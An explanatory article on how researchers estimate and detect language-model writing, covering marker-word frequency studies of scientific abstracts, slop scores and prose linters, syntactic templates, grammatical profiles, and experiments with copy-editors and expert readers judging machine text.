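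The size of the difference between English-speaking and other countries is less certain. In 2022, 92% of papers from English-speaking countries already contained at least one word from the list used for this comparison, against 79% elsewhere, so the estimate for English-speaking countries depends on the small share of papers without one. The standard error is 7 percentage points for the United Kingdom and 14 for Canada. Kobak and colleagues also point out that native speakers may be better at spotting and deleting a chatbot's odd words. If so, part of the difference comes from how people edit rather than how often they use models.

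Surveys give the method's estimates some support. In four surveys from 2023, between 20% and 27% of researchers said they used models for some kind of writing or editing, and the method's estimate for full papers that year is 19%. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used models for writing assistance, and the estimate for 2025 is 77%. The comparison is rough because the Wiley question had only a few hundred respondents, not all of them people who write biomedical papers, and people may not admit to using a model.

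### Estimates that need samples of model text

Another way to find β is to measure p_LLM directly, by having a model write sample text. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* to estimate β for 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They took paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT, had a model reduce each to an outline, and then had it write a new paragraph from the outline. This gave them human and machine versions of much the same content. A model given only a title would have invented its results, and the sample would not have resembled real papers.

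They then measured how many sentences in each version contained each word, and searched for the mixture of the two versions that best fitted the sentences in new papers. Suppose a word occurs in 2% of human sentences, 10% of model sentences and 4% of the sentences in new papers. The rate in new papers is a quarter of the way from the human rate to the model rate, so an estimated 25% of their sentences came from a model. The real calculation does this for the full vocabulary at once.

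Liang and colleagues estimated that by September 2024, language models had modified 22.5% of sentences in the abstracts of computer-science papers, 8.9% in Nature-group journals and 7.7% in mathematics. When they tested the method on mixtures they had made themselves, containing 0% to 25% model text, the error stayed below 3.5 percentage points. For computer science in November 2022, before ChatGPT's release at the end of that month, the method still gave 2.4%, presumably almost all false positives.

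The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the sample resembles the text authors actually produce with models. If the model in the example had used the word in 6% of its sentences instead of 10%, the same papers would give an estimate of 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues compare two mixture-model estimates for the abstracts of computer-science papers in early 2024, 35% from Geng and Trotta and 18% from Liang's group. The two estimates relied on sample text produced with different models and prompts. The method of Holzwarth and colleagues needs no sample, but it assumes that the human trend would have continued.

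Much of the remaining disagreement between studies comes from what they count, as the figures for 2024 show.

| Source | Texts | What the figure describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | minimum share of abstracts with help | 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | PMC abstracts | share of abstracts with help | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | PMC full papers | share of papers with help in any part | 52% |
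| Liang and colleagues | computer-science abstracts, September | share of sentences that a model substantially changed | 22.5% |

If a model rewrote two of an abstract's eight sentences, Holzwarth and colleagues count the whole abstract, while Liang and colleagues count a quarter of it. When Liang and colleagues had a model proofread abstracts, their estimate rose by only about one percentage point, so their method largely misses authors who use a chatbot to correct their grammar. Holzwarth and colleagues would count such an author if the correction added a marker word.

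### The fall of “delve”

Both approaches assume that marker words remain reliable evidence of LLM use, but authors read about these words in the news and may stop using them. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked monthly word frequencies in about 1.3 million abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of papers mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. "Delve" and "intricate" became more common through 2023 and began to decline in April 2024. In March and April of that year, researchers published the first lists of words that ChatGPT overused, including "intricate".

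Geng and Trotta think that authors learned of these words' reputation and began to remove them. Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have lowered the frequencies later than April, since authors would first have had to use it. They also point out that "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept becoming more frequent. Both words are too ordinary to arouse suspicion, and the paper that had named them drew far less attention than the early lists.

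The timing suggests that avoidance caused the first drop, but newer models probably contributed to the later decline. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had several OpenAI models edit human texts and measured which words the models added. The early models added "delve" more consistently than almost any other word, but the preference was much weaker in GPT-5.

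An author can also tell the chatbot to avoid the words. Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". The four words still appeared, but less often than after an ordinary revision.

The estimated share of chatbot-assisted PMC abstracts, based on hundreds of marker words, rose from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. Counting only "delve" would give the impression that scientists began to give up chatbots in the spring of 2024. Geng and Trotta therefore recommend measuring common words, including those that models use less often than people do. For example, "is" and "are" have become steadily rarer in arXiv abstracts, and few authors are likely to add them back deliberately.

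### People who talk like chatbots

People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also pick up marker words and use them without a model's help, which could make their papers look assisted. Researchers cannot determine from papers alone how common this is, because nobody knows whether a person or a model wrote each sentence. They have therefore turned to unscripted speech, where speakers cannot paste in a model's text.

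Yakura and colleagues transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation. They predicted how often each word would have appeared without ChatGPT by using other words that had followed the same trend before its release and that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than predicted (95% range 22% to 63%) between 13 and 18 months after the release. By the last six months of data, ending in April 2026, it had fallen to 15% below the prediction. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than predicted.

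They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After a three-minute break with unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words without realising it, but it covered only one session, so it cannot show how long the habit lasts.

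A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a weaker and less even change in 22.1 million words of conversation from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. It tracked 20 words that models overuse, possibly because of training on human preferences. Fourteen became more common and six became less common. The overall rise was moderate but statistically significant, while a set of synonyms showed no clear change. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether the speakers were imitating chatbots or the language was changing on its own.

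"Crucial" became about 25% less common in these podcasts, although it had one of the largest excess frequencies in the PubMed abstracts. Podcast guests and biomedical authors are different groups, but the drop makes it harder to explain the word's rise in papers as a general fashion. The rise of "delves" in papers is also far too large to be explained by the kind of imitation that Yakura and colleagues measured. An increase of 44% multiplies a word's frequency by 1.44, and "delves" appeared in abstracts 28 times as often as the trend predicted.

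Imitation is a more serious problem for the estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues, which depends on common words and on the few papers that contain none of them. With the list they used to compare countries, 95% of all papers in 2025 contained a marker word. Their estimate that 68% of papers were assisted implies that about 84% of unassisted papers would be expected to contain one. If imitation had raised that share to 88%, the estimate would fall to (0.95 − 0.88) / 0.12, or 58%. If the words occur independently, unassisted authors would need to use them only about 16% more often to produce this change, which is within the range of the shifts in podcasts.

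Avoidance has the opposite effect. If unassisted authors had become wary of marker words and the share had dropped to 80%, the estimate would rise to 75%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge both effects and say it is unclear which is stronger. They believe that changes in people's own vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing by models. That is reasonable for the first years after ChatGPT, but the trend from 2018 to 2022 becomes a less reliable guide to unaided writing each year. Even with a moderate error of this kind, it would still be true that a large share of biomedical papers had help from models by the end of 2025, though the exact figure of 89% might be wrong.

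### Why the estimate convicts no single paper

Even a perfect estimate for a corpus would be little help in judging one paper in it. Suppose that exactly 68% of abstracts in December 2025 had help from a model. The mixture equation then implies that "these" appears in about 58% of assisted abstracts and 33% of unassisted ones. About 79% of abstracts that contain the word had help, compared with about 57% of those that do not. Finding "these" in an abstract therefore raises the probability of assistance from 68% to 79%, which is too small an increase to support an accusation. The corpus estimate can still be precise, because small differences in probability add up over tens of thousands of abstracts.

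"Delves" is much better evidence, but it has the same limitation. Its ratio of 28 means that about 27 of every 28 abstracts containing the word in 2024 were in excess of the number expected from the earlier trend. Roughly 360 of every 10,000 such abstracts would have contained "delves" anyway, and the count can't be used to identify them. For an author who had always used the word, the probability of assistance would be far lower than 27 in 28.

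Assistance does not imply misconduct either. A marker word can enter a paper because a chatbot translated a paragraph, polished its English or invented its content, and word counts cannot distinguish these uses. Liang and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen computer-science papers from February 2024 and found two that disclosed using a model. Models were used for an estimated 18% of the sentences in computer-science abstracts that month, so it is very likely that more than two of the 200 papers had help, but the estimate cannot be used to identify the others.

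## Composite scores and measures of sentence patterns

A list of frequency ratios shows which phrases a model overuses, but it gives no single figure for ranking models or comparing two drafts. Composite scores combine several counts into one number. An example that other programmers have built into their own tools is the slop score of EQ-Bench, a group of language-model tests by Samuel Paech, the first author of *Antislop*. It uses three rates:

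- words from a list of overused words, per 1,000 words of text
- trigrams from a similar list, per 1,000 words
- contrasts of the "not X but Y" family, per 1,000 characters

The rates have different typical sizes, so the program first puts each of them on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised rate = (rate − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The minimum and maximum come from the models on EQ-Bench's leaderboard, with some padding at the ends. *SlopScoreTool* (2026), an independent version that its developer tests against EQ-Bench's code, then combines the three normalised rates as

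slop score = 60 × words + 25 × contrasts + 15 × trigrams.

The score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more slop. In the tool's sample report, a text of 180 words contains four listed words, three contrasts and one listed trigram. The words add 28.9 points, the contrasts add the maximum of 25, and the trigram adds the maximum of 15, for a total of 68.9. This version leaves out the second stage of contrast matching in EQ-Bench's code, so the two programs can give the same text different scores.

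### Scoring a forty-word passage

Here is an invented passage of 40 words and 218 characters:

> Mara studied the tapestry by the door. Her voice was barely above a whisper when she finally spoke. It wasn't a warning. It was a promise. Outside, the rain had stopped, and nobody in the kitchen moved or answered her.

"Tapestry" is on EQ-Bench's word list. The example assumes that it is the only listed word here and that the trigram list includes "voice barely whisper", which is what is left of the second sentence's stock phrase after the program removes stopwords. The third and fourth sentences form a contrast. The table uses round, invented maximums and sets every minimum to zero.

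| Found in the passage | Rate | Assumed maximum | Normalised rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 listed word | 25 per 1,000 words | 50 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 1 contrast | 4.6 per 1,000 characters | 2 | 1.00 (capped) | 25 |
| 1 listed trigram | 25 per 1,000 words | 4 | 1.00 (capped) | 15 |

The passage scores 70. A story of 1,000 words and 5,500 characters that opened with it and contained no other hits would score about 7. A single phrase can move the score of a short text by 15 points or more, and *SlopScoreTool* warns that results are unstable below about 100 words.

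The weights alone also don't determine how much each match adds to the score. Words carry four times the weight of trigrams, but in the 1,000-word story a second listed word would add 1.2 points and a second listed trigram 3.75, because the trigram scale is much narrower.

### Searching for "not X but Y"

A program finds contrasts with regular expressions, which are compact descriptions of text patterns. This simplified one ignores capital letters:

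`(not|isn't|wasn't) [^.;:?!]{2,120}[.,;] (it|that)('s| is| was)`

The first bracket matches any of three negative words. The next part matches X, which can be 2 to 120 characters long and cannot contain any of the listed punctuation marks. The rest matches a full stop, comma or semicolon, then "it" or "that", then a form of "to be". The whole expression matches both "It wasn't a warning. It was a promise." and "It's not a tool, it's a platform."

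It also falsely matches "The shop wasn't open. It was Sunday", where the second sentence explains the first rather than correcting it. It misses "It was less a warning than a promise", which makes the same contrast without any of the negative words.

Paech and colleagues use five longer expressions. One skips cases where a unit of time such as "minutes" or "years" directly follows the negative word. Another has more than thirty exclusions, including "right", "sure" and "smiled", presumably added after they produced false hits in testing.

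In this kind of search, some models used "It's not X, it's Y" constructions 6.3 times as often as people. That ratio is far below the one for "elara", but it is less likely to depend on a handful of human occurrences. Rates differ a good deal between models.

False hits and missed cases affect the ratio differently. Suppose the construction appears once per 10,000 characters in human text and ten times per 10,000 in a model's text. If the search also returns one false hit per 10,000 characters in both texts, the measured rates are 2 and 11, and the ratio drops from 10 to 5.5. If the search misses half the cases in both texts, the ratio stays at 10. False hits would exaggerate the ratio only if they were disproportionately common in the model's text, which is possible for a model that writes many short sentences.

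### Prose checkers and how recent models score

Rule-based prose checkers run the same kind of search and show the user where the matches are. *Slop Guard* (2026) is a linter, a type of program normally used to find faults in code. Its rules draw on EQ-Bench's data, Wikipedia's guide to the signs of AI writing, and a rubric written for a language-model judge, although the linter runs without a judge. *dslop*, another linter, flags dashes and "it's not X, it's Y". It also runs statistical checks for uniform sentence rhythm and unusually even word frequencies.

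NC Bench's *Bad Writing Habits* uses rules to check fiction written by language models for overused words, adverbs and names, but also for passive voice, clichés and weak dialogue tags, which writing teachers objected to long before chatbots existed. A total over these checks therefore mixes wording typical of language models with ordinary faults of style.

Separate results are more informative than a composite score. On 9 March 2026, NC Bench (2026) had GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, write a horror scene about being alone in an eerie place at night. The scene scored 100% for character names, place names and clichés, 97.5% for overused adverbs, and only 57.5% for overused words, where higher is better. Averaging the results for names, places, adverbs and words gives 89%, which hides the low score for overused words.

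The same thing seems to happen across models. As of 21 February 2026, the average score for overused words on NC Bench's *AI-ism word frequency* was 31.8% over 18 scenarios. GPT-5 scored 74.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.8% and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash scored 41.4%. NC Bench's broader *AI-isms* category covered 118 models by 1 June 2026. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite had the highest score, 93.4%, followed by GPT-5 with 92.1% and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 with 91.6%. The top scores are higher and closer together in the broader category, probably because most good models pass its checks for names and places.

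The file checker *slop-score* gives rough reference values for EQ-Bench's scale, where lower is better: about 10 for human writing, about 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the upper 40s for GPT-4o and the upper 70s for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The human value is above zero because people use the listed words too.

### Variety of vocabulary

Every score so far depends on someone having listed the right words or patterns. Lexical diversity is the simplest measure that needs no list. The type-token ratio measures it by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8.

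Longer texts have lower type-token ratios because they repeat more of their words. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) corrects for this by calculating the ratio for words 1 to 500, then words 2 to 501, and so on, and averaging the results. In the sample output of *slop-score*, a 2,116-word text has an ordinary ratio of 0.31 and a MATTR of 0.50.

Low diversity can reveal damage that a word list would miss. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12b to avoid about 8,000 patterns, using a common method based on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The patterns appeared 81% less often, but a combined measure of lexical diversity, which includes MATTR, fell to 74% of its original level.

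A program can also look for phrases that recur within a single text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) did this for *The Inner Life of an AI*, a book that ChatGPT wrote. "Despite these challenges" occurs 16 times in the book and "I began to" more than fifty times. A list of odd words would miss both phrases, since neither contains one. The method needs a long text and cannot find habits that show only across many texts.

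### Repeated sentence structures

Two sentences can share a structure but hardly any words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". Both consist of an article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective and noun, but the only word they share is "a".

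To find repeated sentence patterns, Shaib and colleagues used a standard tagging program to replace every word in a set of texts with its part of speech. They called the 100 most frequent part-of-speech sequences of a given length in that set syntactic templates. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template.

They also measured repetition with the compression ratio, the size of a file divided by its size after compression. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. When applied to the sequence of parts of speech, the ratio captures repeated structures of all lengths.

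The table shows some of their results for summaries of film reviews, with templates six words long.

| Source | Texts with a template | Templates per word | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 46.4% | 0.040 | 5.31 |
| Human reviews that the models summarised | 29.3% | 0.001 | 5.82 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 0.041 | 6.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.6% | 0.043 | 6.29 |
| Llama-2-70B | 99.3% | 0.123 | 6.36 |

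On average, 95% of model summaries contained a template, compared with 38% of the human texts. Part of this gap comes from length, because longer texts have more chances to contain a template. Per word, GPT-4o used templates about as often as the people who wrote summaries, while Llama-2-70B used them three times as often. The compression ratio separates GPT-4o from the human summaries more clearly, but it also tends to rise with the amount of text.

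Genre affects the template rate just as much. In summaries of medical evidence, 83.3% of human texts contained a template, close to the models' average of 88.3%. Such summaries follow a fixed form. A high template rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate in human texts of the same kind and length.

The measure can also compare two sets of machine-written text. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found a template in every story of TinyStories, an older collection of simple model-written stories, and in 88.9% of its own stories. Again, the vocabulary had changed too. "Once upon a time" occurred in 59% of the older stories, while the most frequent four-word phrase in the new ones, "took a deep breath", occurred in 7%.

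Shaib and colleagues could also check where templates come from, because the developers of one model, OLMo, published its training data. About 75% of OLMo's templates were common in a sample of its pretraining text, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. The model had learned them by the first saved checkpoint, long before any training on human preferences. A high template rate, like a stock phrase, is therefore poor evidence that a model learned to write what a judge prefers.

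### Grammatical profiles

Templates show that a structure recurs, but not whether people would use it as often. Grammatical profiles compare model prose with human writing on the rates of several dozen features, such as passives, past-tense verbs and first-person pronouns. Most of the studies use a set of features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s to describe how speech and various kinds of writing differ.

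In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues gave six models the first 500 words of human texts and had them write the next 500. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses, such as "leaving him alone" in "She closed the door, leaving him alone", two to five times as often as people. They used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, 1.5 to 2 times as often. A program given only 66 such features correctly identified whether a text came from humans or from a particular one of the six models 66% of the time. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

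A word list would miss the participial clauses, because almost any verb can form one. It would also miss the loss of words such as "I" and "my", which makes an essay read as less personal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found half as many pronouns in essays that people wrote with a model as in essays they wrote themselves, along with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Models asked to make minimal edits to existing essays still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas people revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

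*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) found that models used more present participles and nominalisations than either expert writing or student reports from before chatbots, so expert-like formality doesn't fully explain their style. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also describes ChatGPT's style as dense with nouns, nominalisations and adjectives. In scientific prose, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that model paraphrases contain more negations and adverbial clauses than the originals, and fewer conjunctions.

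Human writers also differ from one another, so a profile has to allow for that variation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares a model's continuation of a text with the human author's continuation, and divides the average difference by the standard error of the differences between consecutive passages of human text. A model gets a large value only if it differs from the author more than human passages normally differ from each other. Style also varies with the kind of writing, so *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 67 features separately for conversation, research papers, how-to guides, stories and news.

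### Overlap with the web

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a text already exists elsewhere. Its Creativity Index compares the text with about 900 million web documents. For a chosen length L, it marks every word that lies inside a run of at least L words found in those documents. The share of unmarked words is the text's L-uniqueness, and the index adds up this share over a range of lengths.

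Suppose the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear on the web as a run, but no run of five or more words that extends past the sixth word does. At L = 5 and L = 6, the program marks six words, so the uniqueness is 0.4. At L = 7 and L = 8, it marks none, so the uniqueness is 1. The sum over these four lengths is 2.8, compared with 4 for a sentence with no matches.

Professional writers and historical figures scored on average 66.2% higher on the index than the models did, with gaps of 52.2% for novels, 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches. Prompts that urged ChatGPT to be bold or original made no significant difference. The models included ChatGPT and Llama 2, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The index can detect any borrowed phrase, including one that isn't on any list.

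Training on human preferences lowered the models' index by 30.1% on average. The drop was larger for exact matches than when close paraphrases also counted. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models may have settled into a style that people prefer. So preference training probably narrows a model's wording, even though the sentence templates in OLMo's output come from an earlier stage of training.

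The index measures only how rare a text's phrasing is, so ten random words would match nothing on the web and earn a perfect score. The score also depends on which documents the program searches. A famous novel would score zero if copies of it remained in the collection, so Lu and colleagues removed copies and quotations of older human texts. Conversely, models that learned from newer or private text can look original when they repeat passages that the collection lacks.

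### Weights, genres and ageing lists

The arithmetic of a composite score doesn't determine its weights, and two sets of weights that both look reasonable can give opposite results about which text has more slop. Suppose text A has normalised rates of 0.6 for words, 0 for contrasts and 0.2 for trigrams, and text B has 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. With EQ-Bench's weights of 60, 25 and 15, A scores 39 and B scores 41. If words counted for 70 and contrasts for 15, A would score 45 and B 36. Fitting the weights to readers' ratings would give them a better basis, provided the readers agreed with one another.

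The scale can shift too. If a model joined the leaderboard with twice the previous maximum of listed words and EQ-Bench recalculated the limits, every other model would lose about half of its points for words, though its writing had not changed. *SlopScoreTool* avoids this by using one fixed version of the method. It also prints the three rates and the location of every hit, so an editor can ignore the total.

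A list made from one genre can miss slop in another or flag words that belong there. An essay on tax policy is unlikely to contain "flickered" or "barely above a whisper", so it could score well on a list made from stories even if "crucial" and "underscores" appear in every paragraph. Paech and colleagues note that their method finds different patterns in creative and professional writing. EQ-Bench's lists come from model essays as well as fiction, but *SlopScoreTool* warns that they may still overlook slop in technical and instructional texts. A human historian of weaving would get a hit for each "tapestry" unless she used the tool's option to exclude a necessary term.

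Word lists also go out of date. *Slop Guard* cites a 25-fold increase in "delves" after 2023, but by its release in February 2026, the use of "delve" in research abstracts had been falling for almost two years. A new model can score well on an old list because it produces less slop, or because it overuses words not yet listed. Making a new list for each model solves this, but scores from different lists are not comparable. Grammatical patterns may change more slowly than overused words. Reinhart and colleagues found an excess of participles and nominalisations in GPT-4o's generation of models, and the same excess appeared in the 2026 comparison with student reports.

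## Whether the scores match readers' judgments and work on a single text

Fitting a composite score to readers' ratings only makes sense if readers roughly agree on which texts are slop. Shaib and colleagues tested whether they do by having professional copy-editors mark up news articles and answers to search queries. The study defines "slop" broadly, as low-quality text that seems to come from a model, so it shows how much of this broader category could be captured by counting words and phrases.

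They sorted the faults that their 19 experts had named into seven codes, in three groups:

- information utility: low density (many words for little content) and poor relevance
- information quality: factual errors and bias, which includes lacking a point of view where the text needs one
- style quality: structure (repetition and templates), coherence, and tone (which includes unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language)

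Most slop metrics measure structure and a small part of tone. The other five codes are beyond them.

The 150 news articles included human originals and machine-written versions of the same stories, and averaged 871 words. The search answers averaged 55 words and came from several models responding to 100 queries that people had typed into Bing. Five copy-editors annotated a pilot batch and met to agree on how to use the codes. Three of them, each with at least 15 years of experience, then did the main annotation. An editor first said whether a text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and gave each passage one or more codes. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so the researchers could compare their judgments.

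### How far the editors agreed

A standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On average, the editors called 36% of texts slop. Two editors who each labeled 36% of texts slop at random would agree on 54% of all texts (0.36² + 0.64²). The kappas for the three pairs of editors were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, and the highest corresponds to agreement on only about 59% of texts. For news articles alone, the highest kappa was 0.29. Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, so Shaib and colleagues also used Gwet's AC1, which corrects for this. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.21 overall and from 0.12 to 0.42 for news.

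The editors agreed more on where the problems were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the text that one editor highlighted in the articles overlapped with the other's highlights. This probably overstates their agreement. One editor marked 12.6 passages per article and another 3.7, and an editor who highlights a lot will cover many of a colleague's passages by chance. The calculation also treats text as perfect agreement if neither editor marked anything in it.

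Among the seven codes, AC1 was highest for factual errors (0.75) and bias (0.73). It was lowest for structure (0.15), the code closest to what a slop metric counts.

The codes that significantly predicted a slop label depended on the kind of text. In news articles, they were bias and poor coherence, tone, density and relevance. In search answers, they were factual errors and structure. Repetition and templates did not significantly predict which news articles the editors would call slop. The predictors for news articles also varied by editor. Density, relevance, factual errors and bias significantly predicted one editor's labels, only density did for another, and no code did for the third.

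### How well programs reproduce the labels

Shaib and colleagues then tried to predict the editors' labels from features that a program can measure. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen slop text higher than a randomly chosen non-slop text. Guessing gives 0.5. The best set of features described syntax, such as parts of speech, the depth of sentence structure and the share of passives. It reached 0.64 (±0.06) with one statistical method and 0.68 (±0.09) with another. Vocabulary features did worse, as did a set of standard text metrics that included compression ratios and template rates.

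None of these sets contained a list of overused phrases, so the study didn't directly test a score like EQ-Bench's. Its vocabulary features were general ones, such as word lengths and the share of words that occur only once. But a score based on a phrase list would have the same problem, because no score can match all three editors when they disagree with one another.

Language models did no better. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini were given the editors' own guide but labeled only 3% to 8% of texts as slop. The editors had labeled 38% of the texts GPT-5 picked as slop, but they had done the same for about 34% of all the texts, so picking at random would have worked almost as well. The models' kappas with the editors were close to zero, but so were the editors' kappas with one another.

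GPT-5 also marked mostly different passages from the editors. Less than a fifth of the text it highlighted overlapped with their highlights, and it found less than a fifth of what they had marked. Giving it worked examples made little difference. When the researchers asked about one code at a time, GPT-5 marked something in 80% of articles, and the editors had done so in 82%. The editors had also marked 81% of the articles GPT-5 marked, which is about what choosing articles at random would produce. Shaib and colleagues nevertheless take the similar rates as broad agreement about which articles contain slop. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

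Some automatic measures follow readers' judgments. *Science or Slop?* (2026) scores scientific papers on recurring weaknesses in their organisation, including how sections refer to one another. Among human-written papers, the score falls as peer reviewers' ratings rise. However, it measures organisation, which phrase counters don't measure. *SlopBench* (2026) does count surface features, such as repeated openings and stock constructions, but its comparison with crowd judgments was too noisy to interpret.

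### Readers who recognise machine text

Researchers can check how often readers correctly tell whether a machine wrote a text, because the question has a right answer. Most people do this badly: *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether short self-descriptions were machine-written. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

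*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that these frequent users do far better. Each of its five experiments used 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 that a model wrote from the same headlines, subtitles and approximate lengths. Readers labelled each article as human or machine, rated their confidence and explained their decision in a paragraph. They were not told which answers were right.

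In the first experiment, four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing correctly identified 57% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled about 52% of the human-written ones as machine-written. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing or editing identified 93% and mislabeled 3%. These five then read the other four batches.

| Machine articles written by | Caught by majority vote | Caught by single readers | Human articles wrongly accused by single readers |
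|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% to 97% | 0% to 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% to 100% | 0% to 30% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 87% to 100% | 0% to 10% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17% to 100% | 0% to 10% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known signs | 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 23% |

The majority vote of the five readers was wrong about one article in 300 and never labeled a human-written article as machine-written. A single reader was much less reliable. One of the five detected none of the 30 machine-written articles in the last batch, because that reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author.

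Frequent use of chatbots was not enough to make someone an expert. Russell and colleagues tried out ten more people who often used chatbots and had edited their output. Five passed a short trial, and four of them scored at least 90% on the first batch. Because the researchers used that batch to help choose the experts, the other four batches are the fairer test.

### What the expert readers noticed

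Vocabulary came up in 53% of the experts' explanations, more than any other kind of clue. Sentence structure came up in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and the style of quotations in 22%. So the experts used much of what slop metrics count, but also clues that are much harder to measure, such as originality.

The last batch of articles tested whether the experts could detect machine writing without its usual vocabulary. Russell and colleagues paid the experts for lists of the signs they looked for, compiled these into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that someone using the guidebook would not catch. The experts cited vocabulary in 57% of their correct explanations for ordinary o1-pro articles and in 42% for the disguised ones. They still found some odd word choices, such as wheat that "stores" a lineage, and noticed that the articles gave people titles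 like "Dr." far more often than human journalists do. Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of the machine articles. A metric that counts only the listed words would probably have missed many of them.

Paraphrasing instead led readers to mention vocabulary more often, in 88% of correct explanations for paraphrased GPT-4o articles, up from 70% for the originals. GPT-4o also did the paraphrasing, so it presumably added more of the words it overuses. Readers also noticed that the quotations in these articles had the same format and appeared in the same position, such as the end of a paragraph.

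Relying on vocabulary can also mislead. The reader who relied on it most had never used Claude and did not know which words it overuses. On the Claude batch, this reader missed a fifth of the machine articles and labeled 30% of the human ones as machine-written. A word list made for one model has the same weakness when applied to another. Across all five readers, 31% of the explanations for mislabeling human articles mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "crucial".

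Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human readers and models from 2026. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used language models as the readers instead. Their team includes all three researchers from the earlier study and an employee of Pangram, a company that sells a detector. They gave 72 models one text at a time and asked whether a person or a machine had written it. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The models' explanations often cited hedged claims and openly stated morals, which a list of words would not capture.

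Other evidence suggests that wording is not essential for detection. *StoryScope* (2026) separated human from machine fiction using only features of the narrative, such as how neatly events follow from one another, and scored 93.2% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. But a detector that works on one kind of text may fail on another. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4 marked at most a quarter of passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in mathematical papers as wholly or partly machine-written. On a broad mixture of texts, Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones.

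### How many words a count needs

A phrase counter has much less to go on than these readers. Suppose a metric finds 3 hits (matches with its list) per 1,000 words of machine text and 1 per 1,000 words of human text. These rates are invented, but a threefold difference would be large for a whole list. If hits occur independently, the probability that a text contains none is

P(no hits) = e^(−expected number of hits).

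A 300-word passage should contain on average 0.9 hits if a machine wrote it and 0.3 if a person did. By the formula, 41% of machine passages (e^−0.9) and 74% of human passages (e^−0.3) contain no hits. If the metric flags every passage with at least one hit, it will miss 41% of machine passages and wrongly flag 26% of human ones.

Machine and human texts are easier to tell apart when they are longer. In 3,000 words, the expected number of hits is 9 for a machine text and 3 for a human one, and flagging texts with six or more hits catches about 88% of machine texts while wrongly flagging about 8% of human ones. The table shows how the results change with length and threshold.

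| Words | Hits needed for a flag | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 59% | 26% |
| 300 | 2 | 23% | 4% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 88% | 8% |
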